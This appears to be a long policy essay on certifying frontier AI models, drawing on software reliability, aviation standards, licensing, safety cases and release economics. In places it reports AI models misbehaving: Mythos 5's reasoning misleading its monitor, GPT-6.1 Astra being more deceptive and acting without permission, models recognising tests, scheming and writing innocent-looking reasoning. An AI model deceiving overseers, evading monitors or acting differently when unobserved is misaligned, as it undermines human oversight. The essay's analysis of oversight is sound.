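*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a certification target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

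They then examined two ways around the problem, both of which AI developers also use. One is to find and fix bugs, then extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, fixing a handful of bugs cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because each successive bug causes failures less often. A developer who retrains a model after each incident faces the same diminishing returns, and retraining may also change behaviour that was fine before.

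The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, run all three, and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, the rate could be as high as about one in 100 hours. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can show that versions do not fail independently, but can never establish independence at the level of reliability an airliner needs.

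This applies to using one AI model to monitor another. If an agent misbehaves in one job in 1,000 and its monitor misses one such case in 100, one job in 100,000 should go wrong unnoticed, provided the two errors are unrelated. They were related when Anthropic tested a monitor on Mythos 5's transcripts, because the reasoning that led the agent to misbehave also misled the monitor.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about the whole range of evidence, including good engineering practice. Combining different kinds of evidence helped, but the reliability that could be demonstrated often still fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. They thought society could accept such systems with limited confidence, do without them, or openly set a less demanding requirement, which would be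 a political decision about acceptable risk.

### Why process counts as evidence

Aviation regulators make up for incomplete knowledge of software partly by examining how a company writes it. Under the usual standard, DO-178, engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test the code against the requirements. For the most critical software, they must also show that their tests exercised every decision in the code, and someone other than the programmer must do many of the checks.

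Littlewood and Strigini criticised the standard's position, which they paraphrased as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that engineers still couldn't agree on what reliability they could infer from a system's compliance with a comparable industrial standard. They also objected to people citing their 1993 argument in defence of the existing rules. In their view, a finding that the evidence falls short is a reason to collect more of it.

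There is a better defence of process, though. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose testing a theory that starts from the possibility that a program has no faults at all. Let $q$ be the probability that it is fault-free, and $p$ its failure rate per use if it isn't. A simple version of the idea is

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ uses}) = q + (1-q)(1-p)^n$$

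This probability never falls below $q$, however large $n$ becomes. If careful design and checking justify 95% confidence that the code has no faults, there is at least a 95% chance that no fault will ever cause it to fail, even over the life of a fleet. A good design process might support that prediction, which testing alone could not.

For a large language model, $q$ is effectively zero. Nobody thinks any current model is free of faults, and nobody has written a complete specification of what would count as a fault. Only the second term remains, and it shrinks with use. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the chance of completing 10,000 jobs without a failure is 37%, and the chance of completing 100,000 is about 0.005%. An auditor can still learn a lot from how a developer trained a model, as Anthropic's decision about the exercises on respecting boundaries showed. But good training practice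 can't yet support a claim that a model will never do something, and supporting such claims is the most valuable use of process evidence in aviation.

AI does have the advantage that it can gather more experience. A million copies of a model running around the clock would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini described a smaller version of this in 2011, when cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the method of judging the answers can be trusted. With AI, another model often judges the answers. The developer may also replace the model being tested before the four months are over.

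Strigini (2025) recalls Littlewood asking, in the 1980s, how Airbus had turned its one-in-a-billion requirement into "a claimed fact". Strigini also acknowledges that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. That safety isn't due only to how the software is designed, since it also depends on backup systems, trained crews, investigators who study every crash, and regulators who can ground a fleet.

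The Boeing 737 MAX shows that wrong requirements can make an aircraft unsafe even when its software works largely as specified. Its flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development and had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for well over a year, which was possible because every airline knew which aircraft it had. A regulator trying to recall an AI model whose weights are on the internet would not know who had copies.

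### Machine-learned parts in aircraft

The DO-178 method relies on reviewers tracing requirements to lines of code, which nobody can do with trained weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a substitute called learning assurance. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. It requires developers to freeze the model before approval.

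Take a network that finds the runway in a camera image. The applicant would have to:

1. Define the conditions in which the network will operate, such as types of runway, distances, light and weather.
2. Show that the training and test data cover those conditions.
3. Show that the trained network performs well enough on data it has not seen.
4. Check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.
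5. Monitor the network in flight for inputs outside the agreed conditions.

EASA also wants explanations to suit the people who need them, such as a pilot deciding what to do or an investigator after an accident. In November 2025 it took a step towards binding rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a formal proposal on trustworthy AI that links this work to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a further proposal to adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

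This is probably the closest existing precedent for certifying an opaque model, because EASA accepts that nobody will read the weights and compensates by narrowing the task. Engineers can list most of the ways a runway may look from the air, and other instruments can check the position the network outputs. But nobody can list everything that users might type to a general assistant, and the third step means little if the test data cover only a small part of what will come up. EASA's method could still suit a frontier model in a narrow job, such as sorting maintenance reports into fixed categories. A certificate for that job would give an airline no evidence that the same model could safely order parts.

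### Licensing pilots and doctors

Regulators also license pilots and doctors without being able to inspect how their brains produce decisions. In the United States, an airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flying, written and practical tests, a medical certificate, and separate training for each type of large aircraft, followed by regular checks in a simulator. New doctors pass written exams and then spend years treating patients under the supervision of senior colleagues.

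These exams test only a small part of the job, and examiners infer most of the rest from what they know about people. They assume that a candidate who can land in a crosswind will also recognise a fire, remember that there are passengers on board, and fly worse when tired. Examiners cannot describe the mechanism behind any of this, but they have the same kind of mind as the candidate and can draw on centuries of human experience with other people.

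The same inferences are unreliable for models. Models that scored highly on written laboratory tests did not reliably guide the beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial, and Mythos 5 could call an attack harmful when asked but still carry it out. People also fail to act on what they say, but an examiner knows the common reasons, such as money, fear or exhaustion, and roughly what each looks like.

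Examiners share a human psychology with the people they license, but this does not always help them identify the dangerous ones. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed from his employer that doctors considered him unfit to fly crashed an airliner deliberately, killing all 150 people on board. Harold Shipman, a licensed British family doctor, murdered about 250 patients over more than two decades. Licensing works tolerably well because such people are rare and each can be in only one cockpit or surgery at a time.

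Copying an AI model concentrates the risk that exams miss. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is dangerous in a way that no exam can detect. An airline that hires 10,000 pilots should expect about one dangerous pilot. If it instead runs 10,000 copies of one AI model with the same odds, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all the copies are dangerous, and otherwise none are. The standard deviation rises from about 1 to about 100. An insurer can plan for the pilots, but the risk from the copies is harder to plan for because almost every year would pass without trouble before a disaster occurred.

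Copies do have advantages for an examiner. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from the same point many times and change one piece of evidence, which no accident investigator can do with a pilot. The developer can also send a correction to every hosted copy the same day. A fixed model is more like lithium than like a doctor in that testing one copy gives the examiner some evidence about all of them.

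Supervised practice transfers to AI more easily than the exams do. A company can let a model draft emails before letting it send them, much as a hospital lets a trainee assist before operating. But an update may replace the model that did the practice, whereas a surgeon remains the same person after training. Supervision also requires somebody who can see a mistake coming and take over. A senior doctor can do this in an operating theatre, but a person watching an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour mostly can't.

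Personal liability transfers least well to AI. A reckless pilot risks dying in the crash, and a negligent doctor can lose a career or go to prison. As far as anyone knows, no similar fear restrains a model. The law can penalise its developer, which should make the company more careful about training and release. But a fine affects the model's behaviour only if the company knows how to change it, and OpenAI's trouble with goblins suggests that even harmless habits can be hard to remove.

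### The conditions, and which ones frontier AI meets

Certification without a known mechanism has worked in these fields under fairly similar conditions. No field meets all of them perfectly, but meeting one condition well can partly make up for meeting another poorly.

| Condition | How other fields meet it | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The certified object stays the same | A fixed molecule and dose; a controlled aircraft design; one identifiable person | Partly. A developer can freeze the weights and settings, but usually changes them often |
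| Behaviour under test carries over to use | A molecule cannot recognise a trial; colleagues watch a doctor for years | Partly for capability; not reliably for propensity |
| Examiners know which harms to look for | Liver damage; engine failure; fatigue | Partly. They can count ordinary errors, but new kinds of misconduct keep appearing |
| The evidence can reach the required level of safety | Trials for common side effects; design checks and backups for critical software | Yes for common, tolerable errors; no for rare catastrophes |
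| Knowledge of similar cases supports extrapolation | Pharmacology; engineering; human psychology | Very little, since new models can differ sharply from old ones |
| One failure stays limited | Doctors limit the dose; a pilot flies one aircraft | No by default; partly where ordinary software enforces tight limits |
| The regulator sees the tests and the incidents | Registered trials; crash investigations | Not yet. Much of this depends on what developers agree to share |
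| Somebody can withdraw approval and make it stick | Drug recalls; grounded fleets; revoked licences | Partly. A company can switch off a hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights |
| Somebody with something to lose is responsible | Manufacturers; pilots; doctors | Partly. The company can be responsible, but the model cannot |

Law and money could close some of these gaps. Carpenter and Ezell stress that drug regulation helped create the conditions it depends on, for instance by making companies register experimental drugs. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, so governments can evidently afford close supervision when they want it. Without waiting for any advance in science, a legislature could require AI developers to register tests, report incidents and keep the certified version unchanged.

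It could not create by law a theory that predicts how a new model will behave, or make a model act the same way whether or not it recognises a test. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. The email assistant can meet most of the conditions in the table as long as an employee checks its drafts. An agent with its own login details and open access to the internet fails several of them, and drug trials, aircraft standards and pilot's licences offer no way to certify it.

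## Acting before the system is understood

A developer may want to release an agent next month even though nobody knows how to certify it. The regulator then has roughly four choices. It can certify the agent on present evidence, refuse release until somebody understands the system, allow release under conditions, or leave the matter to disclosure and the courts, which is in effect what happens if it can't decide.

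### The choices and their advocates

In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for deciding on present evidence. He wants independent evaluators to answer "Is this model safe to release?" before every frontier launch, and he accepts that their answer would be "an assessment, not a scientific fact". His main argument is that the US government already makes such decisions, but badly. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

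The libertarian Cato Institute uses the same episode to argue against federal review before release. It complains that nobody knows what made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. It also expects that any agency with this power would come under the industry's influence, or that politicians would use it to punish companies they dislike. Published reasons and a right of appeal could restrain a biased official, but they can't supply a standard for "safe" that the science doesn't yet support. Three former officials and policy experts concede this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, writing that frontier assessment has no settled science and that certifying a system at one point in time fails when the system keeps changing. They still think the government should build a regulator. Cato ends by asking Congress for a statutory process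 limited to significant risks, so its disagreement with Sexton is partly about how much discretion officials would have.

Others would block release, or even development, until researchers know more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban, which would stay in place even if researchers came to understand the technology.

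Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a milder version in November 2026. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he wants developers to agree on capability limits, based partly on how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached "a certain concrete milestone". He didn't say where the first limit should be. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since suggested that the first threshold should prioritise monitorability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A developer could meet that requirement without explaining how its model works internally.

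Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he would slow development instead, possibly with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A pause would hurt his company, Anthropic. But Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, so a developer can evidently wait briefly without a treaty.

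*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is one of the more detailed plans for release under conditions. Under this plan, the government would set minimum safety standards, examine each large developer against them, and have emergency power to recall a model. The AI blogger Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, doubts that any such rules work without a strong safety culture, because people determined to game the rules will succeed. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in protest, also thinks specific rules and laws don't go deep enough.

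Liability is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model in advance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for harm even when nobody can prove they were careless. He would add punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Some states are already suing. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards. In his motion, which Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he argues that OpenAI and its co-defendants admit to providing a service "without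 fully knowing how it works".

Zvi thinks some accidental damage from training would be acceptable if OpenAI could and did pay for all of it. If the damage has no upper limit, the threat of a lawsuit is much weaker, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

### An illustration of the release decision

All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that 1,000 models come before a regulator and 5% of them have a severe hidden flaw. The exam passes every sound model and catches half of the flawed ones. So 950 sound models and 25 flawed ones pass, and the share of passing models with the flaw is

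$$q = \frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5} = \frac{25}{975} = \frac{1}{39} \approx 2.6\%$$

Let $B$ be the benefit of releasing a model, which people get whether or not it is flawed, and $H$ the harm if it is. On average, releasing a model that passed is worthwhile if

$$B - \frac{H}{39} > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad H < 39B$$

The limit depends heavily on how common flaws are and how many the exam catches.

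| Share of all models with the flaw | Share of flawed models the exam catches | Flawed share of those that pass | Release pays if the harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% | 20 times the benefit |
| 5% | Half | 2.6% | 39 times |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 191 times |
| 20% | Half | 11.1% | 9 times |

Nobody knows the first two columns for frontier models. But a regulator can work out what it would have to believe to justify release. If the harm would be 100 times the benefit and 5% of models are flawed, the exam has to catch at least 81% of the flawed ones. A developer who wants approval should then have to show that the exam catches that many, for example by testing it on models with planted flaws.

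The example also shows where liability fails. Suppose the harm would be 100 times the benefit, the company collects the whole benefit, and its assets are worth 20 times the benefit. Because the company can't pay more than it owns, its expected damages are 20/39 of the benefit, or about half, so it gains by releasing the model. The total expected harm is more than two and a half times the benefit. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but only up to the policy limit.

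$B$ is easy to exaggerate. It should be the improvement over what people would otherwise use, which may be small when upgrades are frequent. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more inclined to proceed without permission. The predecessor had been available to customers for less than a month, so they probably lost little.

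### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

If the flaws are independent, a regulator who releases 20 models that passed this exam has about a 40% chance of releasing at least one with the flaw. The benefits of the other models can make up for a harm that people can recover from, but not for one that leaves nobody to enjoy those benefits later, so a regulator shouldn't apply the limit of 39 to that kind of harm.

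Irreversibility matters even when the harm is more modest. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that somebody could develop now or later but never restore. They showed that if people will learn more about the land's value before the later date, leaving it undeveloped for now has an additional value, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it comes from being able to act on what people learn.

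To apply this to the example, suppose that a model which passed the exam would be useful for one year. The regulator can release it now or wait three months for a second exam that would catch 80% of the remaining flawed models. Waiting costs a quarter of the benefit. The two choices are worth

$$V_{\text{now}} = B - \frac{H}{39}, \qquad V_{\text{wait}} = \left(1 - \frac{0.8}{39}\right) \times 0.75B - 0.2 \times \frac{H}{39}$$

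If the harm is 20 times the benefit, releasing now is worth $0.49B$ and waiting is worth $0.63B$. Waiting is therefore better, even though a ratio of 20 is well below the threshold of 39 for immediate release. Waiting is better whenever the harm is more than about 13 times the benefit.

If nobody runs the second exam, though, the same three months reduce the value of release to $0.24B$. A pause has to produce evidence to justify the delay. OpenAI's hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 at least aimed to do this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company used the time for smaller training runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days, such as Amodei suggests, would need a similar plan for what the company must find out.

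Refusing can also be worse than releasing if users switch to something riskier. Suppose they would choose a competitor's equally useful model that nobody had examined. They would then face a 5% chance of the flaw instead of 2.6%, so refusing the examined model would do harm however large $H$ is. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states has this form. It is a good argument against one careful company or country stopping by itself, but a much weaker one against a rule that also binds the competitor.

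### When a certificate makes things worse

The example so far assumes that people use a certified model just as they would without the certificate. If the certificate merely doubled the number of users, the benefit and the harm would both double and the limit would stay at 39.

But people may also take fewer precautions with a certified product. Suppose that companies use the model twice as much and stop checking its work because it has a certificate, so that a flaw does ten times as much harm. Release then does more good than harm on average only if $10H/39 < 2B$, so the harm in the original, checked use must be below 7.8 times the benefit. Without an exam or certificate, the limit was 20 times the benefit. If the harm is ten times the benefit, society gains $0.5B$ on average from an unexamined model that people check, and loses about $0.56B$ from a certified one that they don't check.

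The exam in this example is useful because it removes half the flawed models, and the issuer reports the results honestly. The harm occurs when readers treat a pass as a reason to drop a safeguard that reduced risk more than the exam does. A certifier can guard against this by certifying only deployments that include the safeguard.

### Precaution on both sides

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. Russell's demand is close to these stronger versions, because he wants developers to prove before release that their systems won't do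 certain things.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself, because each carries risks. For example, if a regulator approves a model that is good at finding holes in software, criminals may use it to break into hospital computers. If the regulator refuses, hospitals keep the holes that the model would have found, and criminals with another tool may find them first. The principle seems to give clear advice only when people look at one risk and ignore the other. Sunstein thinks they tend to notice whichever danger is more vivid or familiar.

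He does accept some precaution. When nobody can assign probabilities and one option could end in catastrophe, he thinks it can be sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as this doesn't mean giving up too much. This more clearly supports delaying a training run for a few weeks than banning every chatbot. For cheap measures, such as compulsory incident reports, the Rio version is enough, because the declaration rules out opposing them on the ground that nobody has proved AI will cause a catastrophe.

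### Too early to know, too late to act

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know which changes it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The Fable directive was a small example of controlling a model after it is already in use. According to the Cato Institute, such actions can disrupt businesses around the world that rely on the model. Officials will be more reluctant to suspend a model as more hospitals and banks depend on it, and a certificate that encourages these institutions to adopt the model increases that dependence.

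The law can make late control even weaker. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. To halt training, the government would have to convince a court that there was an imminent risk, explain specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. Wiblin is hostile to the bill, but if he describes it correctly, a developer's ignorance would protect it from the regulator, because nobody can explain specifically how a system will fail without understanding why it behaves as it does.

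Anthropic has reason to want limits on emergency powers after what happened to Fable. ARI's plan also includes limits, but a government with incomplete evidence could satisfy them more easily. An emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. If it did, the order would stay in force for a fixed period while the court decided whether there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That test could still be hard to meet for a danger nobody has seen before.

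Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For a frontier model, this favours providing access through the developer's servers over publishing the weights. It also favours approvals that expire and customers keeping a way to work without the model.

### Approval that has to be renewed

Under conditional approval, a regulator would use a safety case to decide whether to allow one deployment configuration for a stated use, such as the made-up assistant emailing a company's customers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries and says the debate about using them for frontier AI is at an early stage.

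| Claim in the safety case | Evidence | Event that reopens the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can write only to customers on file, and at most 50 times an hour | An auditor reads and tests the ordinary software that enforces this | The company adds a tool or loosens a limit |
| At most 0.8% of its replies contain a serious mistake | A random sample of 3,000 drafts from a period when employees checked them | New weights, or more complaints than this rate predicts |
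| Hostile messages rarely get it to reveal another customer's details | Skilled testers try to trick it, with a stated budget and time | Somebody finds a trick that works |
| Staff can switch it off within an hour | Drills without warning | A drill fails |

Together, the first two claims imply an upper limit on routine mistakes. At 50 replies an hour, the assistant sends at most 1,200 a day, so about ten a day could contain a serious mistake. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, and the regulator still has to decide whether ten serious mistakes a day is acceptable.

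The regulator can also widen access in stages. The assistant might write to 100 customers for a month before it writes to all of them. For models with dangerous skills, Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Each stage produces evidence from real use while a failure can still affect only a few people, but staged access does little to expose rare failures.

Under ARI's plan, companies would also have to report incidents promptly, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. A report from either could lead to a special examination. A report about another developer's model should also be able to trigger one, because models trained in similar ways may share a fault. If one company's assistant starts forwarding invoices to strangers, the regulator should ask other companies about the problem without waiting for their renewal dates.

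Expiry rules have the largest effect on which side is disadvantaged by a lack of understanding. Under the draft bill that Wiblin describes, the stop order expires and the company may carry on unless the government produces evidence again, whereas under conditional approval the permission expires and the company must produce the evidence. When neither side can explain the system, the outcome may well depend on which of these rules applies.

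These measures are expensive for both government and developers. Sexton puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

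Approval at launch comes too late to prevent harm during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

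The guidelines cover how developers train the model, contain it and watch it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures:

- Staff and AI agents search the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating.
- The automated graders that score the model can't see its reasoning, so training doesn't teach it to write innocent-looking thoughts.
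- Developers track how often the model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- A system stores transcripts in a form that nobody can edit later.
- A high-priority alert reaches a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

The rules for deciding perhaps matter more than the list of safeguards. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, that someone other than the case's author must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to answer it. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and OpenAI must have a plan to pause every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the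 argument.

This is much stricter than checking a score against a threshold. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses time and money when they use it. Zvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too. A regulator could go further and appoint the person who writes the dissent.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each step, from research to employee use to public use.

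### What the argument can rest on

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer can make that a system won't cause a catastrophe: the system is unable to cause one, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers vouch for it. These arguments require very different amounts of knowledge about the model's mechanism.

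Arguments about control require the least understanding of a model's internal mechanisms. Engineers can attack the barriers around a model without knowing its goals, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the training system. The company says it relies heavily on isolation during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. Arguments that a model is trustworthy require the most understanding, since tests may not reveal what the model does when it detects no monitoring. Arguments that rely on AI advisers mostly leave the same problem, because somebody has to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

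The safety arguments that least require understanding a model's internal mechanisms are strongest when hardly anyone is using the model. OpenAI keeps frontier training off the live internet, but customers buy agents partly because the agents can use the internet. OpenAI says alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as a model gains access. A safety case that was convincing for an isolated training run may therefore be weak once a customer is using the same model, and a regulator shouldn't let the developer reuse it without new evidence.

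Outside evaluators began testing some of these arguments in November 2026. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether its models could secretly work against their developers. They will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to scheme in this way, that strong tests don't elicit scheming, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. An assessor can investigate all four without fully understanding the models' weights.

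Much of the rest depends on the claim about detectability. If the models' reasoning can hide an attempt, finding no attempts in the records is weak evidence that there were none. Apollo should probably spend a large share of its time on that claim. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can then say how the removal affects its conclusions. Zvi thinks the arrangement is worthwhile but falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

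### The objection that safety cases formalise guesswork

According to Anthropic, probably nobody can guarantee mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world, but a safety case should ideally support a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A critic can fairly ask how that limit was estimated, because only the email assistant's comes from a random sample. Much of the estimate for an agent that might one day deceive its developers comes from experts' judgement, which is still not a measurement when it is presented in a diagram.

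Small doubts also add up. Suppose a case depends on five claims and an assessor is 90% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. A reader who sees five well-supported claims could easily be more confident than that.

Showing that a safety case covers every danger is harder still, because it can deal convincingly with every failure its writers thought of and still miss the one that happens. Zvi worries about the habit of listing dangers and then answering each one, and he doubts that even full compliance with OpenAI's list would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

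Older industries have had this trouble with machines they understood far better. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork to finish. They had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

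Defenders of safety cases can reply that regulators and companies will guess anyway, and that a written guess is easier to challenge. If the Fable directive had included a statement of what officials believed and why, Anthropic could have tested it and the public could have judged it. A dissent like the one OpenAI proposes might also have helped in the Nimrod case, if the dissenter had been free to reject the assumption that the aircraft was safe.

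This reply is persuasive when somebody uses the written case to find and fix its weakest claim, but much less so when an official approves the system based on the final number. A regulator could require each claim to be labelled as resting on measurement, enforced limits or expert judgement. If expert judgement is the only basis for claiming that a configuration of the system won't cause irreversible harm, the regulator should refuse that configuration and tell the developer which evidence is missing. The developer could then gather that evidence or apply for a narrower use that doesn't depend on the claim.
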